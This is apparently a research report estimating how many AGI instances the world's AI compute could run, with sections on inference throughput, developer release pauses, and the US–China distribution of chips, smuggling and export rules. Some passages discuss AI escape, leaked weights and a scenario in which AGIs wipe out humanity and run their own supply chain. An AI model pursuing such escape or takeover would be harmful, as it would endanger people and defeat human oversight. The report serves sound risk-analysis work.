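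Anthropic has also restricted itself. It postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first main stage of training) from November to January, and may postpone it again if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable, a waiting period that Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as experimental.

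Pausing general release has the most direct effect on how many copies of an existing model run, and the pause could last. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these can be released safely, and some people at the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, but also that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

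Suppose a developer has 7 million of the world's 40 million H100e in operation and uses its AGI only for its own AI research. If this research uses 6% of the developer's compute, as Dean forecasts for the leading company in late 2027, the AGI runs on about 1% of the world's compute. The table compares this with wider uses, assuming that 45% of the available compute goes to inference and that the AGI uses all of that 45%.

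| Use of the AGI | Compute running it | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own AI research | 0.42 million H100e | 1% |
| All inference on the developer's chips | 3.2 million H100e | 8% |
| All inference on the world's chips | 18 million H100e | 45% |

Not releasing the model could therefore reduce the population by a factor of seven or eight compared with the developer's other choices, and by a factor of about 40 compared with worldwide use. It would also cut off the revenue that Byrnes expects would fund more chips.

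But an unreleased model could still have many instances. The developer could use it to design drugs or write software, sell the results, and rent more chips to run more instances. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour something close to this. The best models would stay inside the top companies, and outsiders would get limited access through products for business, science or mathematics.

All these restrictions put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are so close together. A company that holds its model back also gives its rivals time to release theirs.

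### How long the confined period might last

Byrnes expects AGI to stay on its developer's own chips for only a few months. Stewart Hunter and Taylor think the period could be substantial, and refer him to their reasons for thinking there could be an AI coldsnap, in which AI stays at about human level for some time.

Byrnes answered that most of these reasons have little to do with how quickly an AGI spreads, because it can spread without any improvement and on chips that already exist. A war over Taiwan would stop new chips from arriving, but the data centres already built would keep running. The war would also make rival governments more eager to steal the model and less cautious about using it. He gave more weight to voluntary restraint, but thought it might delay the spread by only a few months, until less cautious companies such as Meta caught up.

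The two authors conceded some of this. They replied that an AGI that was only just general would be less likely to escape, and that a pause might apply to every company near the frontier, leaving one developer with an AGI and its competitors just short of one. They also thought the arrival of AGI might persuade other developers to take the risks seriously, though it could equally encourage them to go faster. They added that new models take a long time to train, which would delay the successor that might replace the first AGI.

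Byrnes also doubts that the length of the period matters much. It would matter if the developer used its head start for what he calls a pivotal act, something that changes what happens afterwards, such as making the world able to withstand out-of-control AGIs. He thinks this would be extremely hard even with millions of AGIs that did what their developer intended. He expects the developer to spend the time on benchmarks, scientific research, making money and meeting officials, after which the AGIs would spread anyway. He may underrate the research, because if hundreds of thousands of AGIs worked on improving AI, the model that eventually reached most of the world's chips might be a much more capable successor.

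The evidence from 2026 supports Byrnes's view of how soon a developer would lose its monopoly. Its closest American rivals are probably a few months behind, and Chinese developers, who publish many of their models, are perhaps 6 to 12 months behind. But AGIs would still take time to spread to most of the world's compute after the monopoly ended. The five leading American developers together used at most about half of it at the end of 2025, and an AGI developer would face the same delays from contracts and construction that Anthropic faces today. If the weights stay secure, AGIs might run on a large minority of the world's chips for a year or more before they run on most of them, though a leak could shorten that to weeks.

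## How many instances most of the world's compute could run

Half of the AI compute in operation in late 2026 could run about 19 million instances of an AGI at once, if the AGI took about as much compute to run as the best current models. Those instances would do the work of between 6.5 million and 200 million people. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation an AGI would need for a day's work.

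### Two earlier estimates

In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (AI Impacts, September 2016), Katja Grace considered a scenario in which an AI steals most of the world's computing hardware to run its own software. She divided the computing power of all the world's hardware, between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, by that of a human brain. Published estimates for the brain ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. Even the lowest estimate gave fewer than 100 million minds, about 1% of the world's population. The median gave between 200 and 1,500 minds, and a company like Facebook could hire that many people for a few hundred million dollars a year.

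About 40 million H100e of AI chips are running in late 2026. They provide 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is 27 to 200 times Grace's total for all hardware. Grace mostly assumed growth of 25% a year, which would have given at most 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s by now. Carlsmith's later estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is a thousandth of the median that Grace used. Dividing the current chip total by Carlsmith's estimate gives 40 million minds. The lower brain estimate accounts for more of the increase than the extra hardware does.

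Byrnes would divide all the world's compute, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s per AGI, and would plan around the result in most situations. By this calculation, AI chips alone could run 400 million AGIs. If ordinary hardware has grown by 25% a year since Grace's estimate, it could run between 19 million and 140 million more. The calculation assumes that every chip runs only AGIs, at peak speed. For an AGI that is a language model, it is better to estimate how many tokens the chips can produce.

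### How many tokens the chips could write

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many instances of one model, Kimi K2.6, could run on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million Blackwell chips, which Nvidia installs in racks of 72, made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of model ability at the time of the estimate. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

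The estimate covers three kinds of request, in which the model reads 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens and then writes 1,000. The shortest resembles ordinary chatbot use, the middle one a typical request from a coding agent, and the longest a request from an agent late in a long session.

Reading and writing use the hardware differently. During reading, a stage called prefill, the chips can process all the input tokens together, so they fetch the parameters from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens. At 4-bit precision the parameters take up 500 GB, and a GB200 rack reads 576 TB per second, so fetching them takes only 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for 8,000 input tokens takes about 1 millisecond per request, or 100 milliseconds for a batch of 100, so arithmetic speed limits this stage.

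In the writing stage, called decode, the chips have to fetch all the parameters again for every token. For 1,000 tokens, this takes 868 ms however many requests share the fetches. Over those tokens, each request also needs about 0.5 ms to fetch its cache and 0.5 ms for arithmetic. A batch of 100 therefore needs about 920 ms of fetching and only 50 ms of arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

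Operators can use the idle arithmetic units to read the next batch's inputs while the current batch is still writing. A batch then takes as long as its total arithmetic or its total fetching, whichever is longer:

- With 100 requests, arithmetic takes 150 ms and fetching about 920 ms. The rack writes 100,000 tokens in 0.92 seconds, or 109,000 per second.
- With 869 requests, both take about 1.3 seconds, and the rack writes 667,000 tokens per second.
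- With more requests than that, arithmetic is the limit, and a bigger batch only makes each user wait longer.

Epoch AI also accounted for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. With this and some finer details included, each GB200 rack could generate a little over 600,000 tokens per second, and all the racks together could generate 36 billion.

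Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI calibrated its equations against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a collection of inference experiments kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They fit best if chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. The low bandwidth figure includes time spent moving data between chips. Calibration cut the speed of a rack to about 400,000 tokens per second and gave these totals:

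| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Tokens read per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion |

Before calibration, the equations overestimated the speed of the test runs by a factor of 5 on average, though by less for the fastest runs. Even the largest runs used for calibration had far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation.

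As the last column shows, output falls mostly because the chips spend most of their time processing input. From the shortest inputs to the longest, the number of tokens written drops 40-fold, but the number read drops only 2.5-fold.

Chips running agents can skip much of that reading. An agent's next request usually repeats everything in the last one and adds a little, and the chips can keep the results for the repeated part in a cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, many-step agent work now dominates inference traffic, and that more than 95% of the input in its benchmark of that work is already cached. Epoch AI treated every request as new. If 95% of a 128,000-token input is cached, the chips have only 6,400 new tokens to read, fewer than in the shortest case, though they still have to fetch the whole cache to write each token. The capacity for long agent sessions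 is therefore probably several times 0.5 billion tokens per second. The calculations below use the middle case, 6 billion tokens per second.

### From tokens to workers

Ten tokens per second is slightly more than the speed of human thought, while GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks comes to 28 to 278 tokens per second over an eight-hour day. Dividing the three totals by these rates gives the number of human-equivalents working at any moment:

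| Tokens read per 1,000 written | At 10 tokens per second | At 28 | At 278 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2 billion | 710 million | 72 million |
| 25,000 | 600 million | 210 million | 22 million |
| 128,000 | 50 million | 18 million | 1.8 million |

The brain anchor doesn't depend on a token count. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, which one H100e can supply at peak speed. These chips are equal to about 8 million H100e, so they could run about 8 million instances.

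The largest number in the table is about 1,100 times the smallest, although the chips and the model are the same. The figure of 2 billion, about 15 times the number of full-time workers in the United States, holds only if inputs are short and every token is worth as much as a token of human thought. An AGI would probably meet neither condition, because professional work usually involves long documents or histories, and METR's tasks suggest that a model's tokens are worth less than a person's.

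Actual usage also gives reason to doubt the high figures. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's AI models together processed about 5 billion tokens per second, counting both reading and writing. In the short and middle cases, the Blackwell chips alone could process more than 150 billion. Yet Anthropic was rationing its subscribers' use at busy times, which would be odd if the industry had 30 times the capacity it needed. Most of the difference must come from training, idle chips, other uses and models that need more computing power to run than Kimi K2.6.

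### Which chips could run the model

Going by its specifications, the other 60% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 has about as much memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed as the Blackwell racks do. The racks have about 28 million TB per second of bandwidth in total, and Epoch AI puts the total shipped with all AI chips at 68 million to 75 million. The racks therefore have about 40% of the bandwidth, which is close to their share of arithmetic speed.

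Tests with agents give very different results. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, one GB300 chip served 57.5 agents and one H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 therefore served about 41 times as many agents. A Blackwell chip like the GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100e and an H200 as one, so a count in H100e understates the gap by a factor of about 16.

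Nvidia attributes the difference partly to linking 72 chips into one unit. This helps because all 72 chips can share one copy of the model's parameters, which leaves more memory for requests. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB of that, which leaves room for the caches of about 160 requests of 25,000 tokens, or 20 per chip. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB, which leaves room for about 200 requests per chip. A model with ten times as many parameters would need eight H100 servers, with slower links between them.

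The benchmark may exaggerate the weakness of older chips, because it counts only agents that get their tokens fast enough. An H200 could probably run more agents if they worked more slowly. But even if the older Nvidia chips added nothing, the total would not fall by much, because Nvidia had shipped about 4 million chips of the H100's generation by October 2025, about a tenth of the 40 million H100e now running.

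Newer chips from companies other than Nvidia can run large models well. Amazon's Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 by 4% on a 744-billion-parameter model, although the Nvidia system began answering sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

Home computers would be close to useless for a model like this. An RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 GB of memory, so just holding Kimi K2.6 would take 21 of them. Cards in different homes would have to exchange data over the internet for every token.

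### Adjusting the estimate for an AGI

Kimi K2.6 is well behind the best models. It scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 scored 160 and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An AGI would presumably need more computing power to run than Kimi K2.6.

One estimate, based on prices, is that a GPT-5.5 token costs about four times as much to produce as a Kimi K2.6 token. GPT-5.5 sells for $30 per million output tokens and Kimi K2.6 for $4. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Moonshot sells at close to cost.

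A newer estimate suggests a bigger difference. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated the number of AI chips, measured in GB300s, from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 and multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run. With the best current models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so this means 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the best models seem to need 11 to 57 times as much hardware per agent.

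DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 may need different amounts of compute to run, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. A factor of 10 is a compromise between them and could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

The next adjustment is for training and experiments. If the whole world divided its chips as the leading developers do, about 45% of the available compute would run the AGI. The true fraction depends on how the model spread. People who downloaded a leaked AGI would not need to train it, so they could use all their chips for inference, which would raise the results by a factor of 2.2. By contrast, Li and Bye's deliberately cautious revenue calculation assumed that only 20% of compute would serve paying customers.

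The table shows these steps for three shares of the 40 million H100e. Epoch AI's middle case is 6 billion tokens per second on 8 million H100e, or 750 per H100e. Epoch AI thought 35 tokens per second was the lowest speed users would accept.

| Step | 10% of world compute | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute available | 4 million H100e | 20 million | 36 million |
| Part used for inference (45%) | 1.8 million H100e | 9 million | 16.2 million |
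| Kimi K2.6 tokens per second (× 750) | 1.35 billion | 6.75 billion | 12.2 billion |
| AGI tokens per second (÷ 10) | 135 million | 675 million | 1.2 billion |
| **Instances at 35 tokens per second** | **3.9 million** | **19 million** | **35 million** |

The number of human-equivalents is the AGI's total tokens per second divided by the tokens per second that one person's work takes, then multiplied by three because the instances work 24 hours a day and a person works eight. Half of the world's compute would produce 675 million tokens per second, so if one person's work takes 28 tokens per second, it could run 675 million ÷ 28 × 3 = 72 million human-equivalents. For the brain anchor, each H100e used for inference supports 0.24 of a brain, because chips running language models do about 24% of their peak arithmetic. The number of brains is also tripled for round-the-clock work.

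| One person's work | 10% of world compute | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second (thinking speed) | 41 million | 200 million | 360 million |
| 28 tokens per second (METR tasks, low) | 14 million | 72 million | 130 million |
| 278 tokens per second (METR tasks, high) | 1.5 million | 7.3 million | 13 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (brain) | 1.3 million | 6.5 million | 12 million |

The two METR rows seem the most useful, because they are based on work a model has done. They assume that a model needing far more compute per token would use as many tokens as GPT-5. This may be too pessimistic for routine tasks, which a better model might finish in fewer tokens, and too optimistic for tasks GPT-5 could not do at all.

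The number of instances still depends heavily on input length. With short inputs, half of the world's compute could run 64 million instances instead of 19 million. With 128,000-token inputs and no reuse of the cache, it could run only 1.6 million.

Li and Bye's figures suggest that 19 million may be somewhat high. If they used the benchmark's 57.5 agents per GB300 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, their 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s, or about 83 million H100e. On that assumption, their range for the best models is 0.4 to 2 agents per H100e, compared with the table's 2.1 per H100e used for inference. At 0.4 agents per H100e, half of the world's compute would run fewer than 4 million agents.

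Byrnes wanted the worldwide number partly because of a scenario in which AGIs wipe out humanity and then have to keep their own supply chain running. Seven million workers might be too few for that and 200 million might be plenty, but nobody can yet say which number is closer to the truth.

### How fast capacity is growing

In May, Epoch AI projected that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold per year, the rate at which the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing. Their memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold per year. Bandwidth matters more at first, but in the long run capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of the two.

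Actual growth seems to have been faster for agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with the Inference Performance Index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) to estimate that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold. Because 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold, the average unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

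Multiplying the population table by 1.8 would overstate the number of instances. Much of the improvement probably came from Blackwell chips joining older ones, and the table already treats every H100e as if it were part of a Blackwell rack.

But the finding does affect forecasts. If capacity for agents keeps growing 4.6-fold per year, and better algorithms cut the computing power each instance needs by the factor of 3 per year that Gundlach and colleagues found, the world could run about 14 times as many equally capable instances after a year. If we instead use the growth in arithmetic capacity, which is 2.5-fold, it could run 7.5 times as many. The higher figure may count some progress twice, because Gundlach and colleagues used prices to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, and prices may not reflect improvements in memory and links.

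Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, will probably continue the pattern. In benchmark results from November 2026, it did more than 10 times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation but was at most about twice as good at training (Koparkar 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). Nvidia published these figures about its own product, and ordinary data centres may not match them. But even a fraction of that gain would make H100e a poor guide to how many agents the chips sold in 2027 can run.

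### World share against cost per instance

Going from 10% of the world's compute to 90% multiplies the number of instances by nine. The cost of an instance is much less certain:

| Input | Range | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| World share | 10% to 90% | 9 |
| Tokens per second for one person's work | 10 to 278 | 28 |
| Tokens written per second, by input length | 0.5 billion to 20 billion | 40 |
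| Hardware per token, relative to a cheap open model | 4 to 57 times | 14 |

Multiplying the last three ranges together gives a factor of more than 15,000, but all three would have to be at their extremes at once. If they are independent, it is fairer to combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root. The compute needed per instance then varies by a factor of about 280. Including the share of the world's compute that an AGI would get raises this to only about 420. Knowing the compute needed per instance exactly would therefore narrow the estimate from 420-fold to ninefold, while knowing the share exactly would narrow it only to 280-fold.

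Increasing a model's share of the world's compute matters more when that share is small. A model that runs only on the chips that trained it might have 1% of the world's compute, and expanding to 50% would multiply the number of instances by 50. Going from 50% to 90% would add only 80% more instances. Waiting seven months for better algorithms could add slightly more, about 90%, if the compute needed per instance falls threefold each year.

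## How AI compute is divided between the United States, China and other countries

A country's share of the world's AI compute can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, is an extreme example of how these can differ. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia later found about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sells remote access to Chinese companies. If it does, the chips in Malaysia count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use.

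The difference matters because a government can seize or switch off chips on its own soil, whoever owns them, and can give its own companies orders about chips they own abroad. In ordinary times, contracts decide who uses the chips.

### Where the chips are

The best estimate of where AI compute is located combines customs records with data on Chinese production. Customs records can show where most advanced AI chips go because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this estimate, which dates from October 2026. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18% or so is in all other countries.

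The American share is rising. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), says that 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. If that continues in the second half and world sales grow 2.5-fold this year, the United States will have about 74% of the world's compute by the end of December.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

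A count in H100e may understate China's capacity to run AI models. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier export controls, which limited arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. These roughly 1.5 million chips add up to only about 220,000 H100e, or 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, but they have about 8% of the memory bandwidth of all the AI chips sold by then. The H20s are probably worth less than 8% in practice, because older chips in small servers have done badly in tests with AI agents.

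Many articles still use older figures of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used public information on individual computing clusters to total their performance by country. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. The paper still considered the distribution broadly representative, but warned that national shares could change dramatically. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on China as a lower bound, because it includes only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

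If the dataset missed more clusters in China than elsewhere, China's share in early 2025 was above 15%, which makes the later estimate of 10% surprising. Timing probably explains some of the gap. Buyers acquired about two thirds of the 20 million H100e during 2025, mostly outside China, so the March share is a poor guide to the share at the end of the year. The sample was also so small that a few large Chinese clusters could have raised the 15% figure. The customs estimate seems the better one to use because it is more recent and covers far more of the world's chips.

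### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than that, and the Chinese share had fallen over time.

Epoch AI estimates ownership by assigning chip sales to buyers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. This is fairly easy for China because Nvidia and AMD made special chips to comply with the export controls, and nearly all of those went to Chinese buyers. The estimate for China also includes Huawei's Ascend chips, but it leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

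American companies own more compute than is located in the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates from Epoch AI's data that the main American cloud providers have about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022.

| | Share of compute located there | Share its companies own |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about 80% |
| China | about 10% | just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
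| All other countries | about 18% | at most about 15% |

If American companies own 80% of the world's compute and only 72% of it is in the United States, at least 8% of the total must belong to American companies and be located in other countries. China probably has little of that, so American companies own a little under half of the compute outside the United States and China. This figure is rough, because an error of five points in either percentage could put the 8% anywhere from 3% to 13%, and the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

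### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the Chinese ownership figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

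Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and about 50,000 of the chips that Megaspeed imported seem to be missing from its data centres. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of the trade, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. These adjustments raise the estimate to 530,000 H100e.

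For the other end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. There were probably 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Epoch AI added roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about things smugglers try to hide, and both use some of the same reported cases. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, assuming that smugglers moved fewer of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

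Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. If Chinese customs officers record servers that left Malaysia illegally, the customs-based estimate of China's share may already include some smuggled chips.

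This would help explain why the customs figure is about twice the ownership figure. The ownership figure, just over 5% of 20 million H100e, is about 1.1 million. Adding 660,000 brings the total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute, close to the 10% from customs records. The low and high ends of the smuggling range would give shares of 7% and 13%.

The true number could well be near the top of that range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power use per chip that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1 million H100s, or Blackwells with the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s. Some of those chips may have arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch AI's estimate covers.

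### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was trying to find out how much they rented. The release of Kimi K3, from the same series as Kimi K2.6, had drawn attention to the practice.

The amount of US compute that Chinese companies rent through the cloud is still unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper limit is close to everything that American cloud providers would have left after supplying the leading American developers. Chinese companies can't be renting nearly that much, since Google and Meta need millions of those chips for their own products. Chinese companies also could not outbid American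 developers for very many chips, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI.

Even the lower limit would increase China's share noticeably:

| What the estimate counts | China's share of the world |
|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies legally bought or made, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| The above plus 660,000 smuggled H100e | about 9% |
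| The above plus 670,000 rented H100e | about 12% |
| Compute located in China, from customs records since 2022 | about 10% |
| Clusters known in March 2025 | about 15% |

### Chips made in China

During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least in theoretical speed, partly because legal imports from Nvidia stopped. The United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April and relented in July, but China then limited imports of it.

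Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia sells about 22 million H100e that year, two thirds of a world total of 33 million, Huawei would make at most about 900,000. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects even less. Its estimate, as reported by the Hudson Institute, is that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At 2.5 H100e per chip, Huawei would make 155,000 to 400,000 H100e.

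Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is weaker. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the Hudson Institute says they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei plans large improvements by 2030, but it needs high-bandwidth memory, which American export controls keep it from buying abroad. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

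Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world.

### The export rules in late 2026

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and has refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). In early 2026 it made an exception for chips slightly below the best, including the H200. To get a licence, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Exporters must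 also know who will use the chips and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Progress notes that the rule gives no method for deciding whether a sale takes chips from American customers.

So far, the Chinese government seems to have limited these sales more than the American government has. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If Beijing let in the whole stockpile, the chips would add more than 50% to the compute that Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

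The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main parts:

- A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.
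- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Most sales to American companies operating there are exempt, though exporters must report them.
- An older licence requirement returns for several other groups of countries, which include the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

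If the authorities enforce the rule strictly, Chinese companies will lose most of the chips they rent abroad, and the compute they can use will be close to the amount located in China. This may take time, because cloud providers sometimes deal with shell companies and don't know who their real customers are. The exemption for American companies will probably also increase their share of the chips in Southeast Asia.

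These rules could change again soon. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation from Congress. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, but considers a middle path more likely than either.

### Europe, the Gulf and other countries

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to the forecast behind *Europe 2031*, a scenario about AI and Europe's future. Analysts had put the share at 6% to 7% in early 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5%.

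Few large sites in Europe are publicly known. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major ones together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, which has 470,000 H100e. If Europe had 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, more than half of its compute must have been in smaller or unreported data centres. Much of the known compute is in the Nordic countries. *Europe 2031* forecasts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

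If Europe has about 5%, about 13% is left for the other countries outside the United States and China. There are no good figures for how that is divided among them. In mid-2026, Australia, South Korea and Italy (which is counted in the European total) had no major AI clusters publicly known to be operating. Japan and Malaysia both plan data centres of several hundred megawatts. Malaysia probably already has significant compute, since Megaspeed's 86,000 chips there would be at least 0.4% of the world's compute if each counts as one H100e, and more if many are Blackwells.

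The Gulf states may soon have much more. The UAE has announced 5 gigawatts of AI data centres and Saudi Arabia 3.5. Elsewhere, developers have announced 5 gigawatts in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 2.5 in Brazil. Together these projects would provide almost 24 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 30 gigawatts that existed worldwide at the start of 2026.

Many announced projects will be late or will never be built, and some countries build much faster than others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the time from approval of a large data centre to the first running chips:

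| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Building quickly matters more to investors than cheap electricity does. In a financial model of ten countries, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The UAE's position is less secure than its building times suggest, because Iran has threatened data centres there, including one that OpenAI plans to use. If a long war delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall from first to sixth in the model.

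A new data centre abroad also doesn't necessarily give the host country more control over compute. American cloud companies often build in other countries, and the November rule makes it easier for them than for local companies to get chips in places like Malaysia and Brazil. The Malaysian or Brazilian government could shut down such a site, but it could not easily replace the chips.

### How the shares could change

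The *Europe 2031* forecast gives the United States a little less than 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China about 15%, Europe about 5% and other countries 11%. World capacity would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370.

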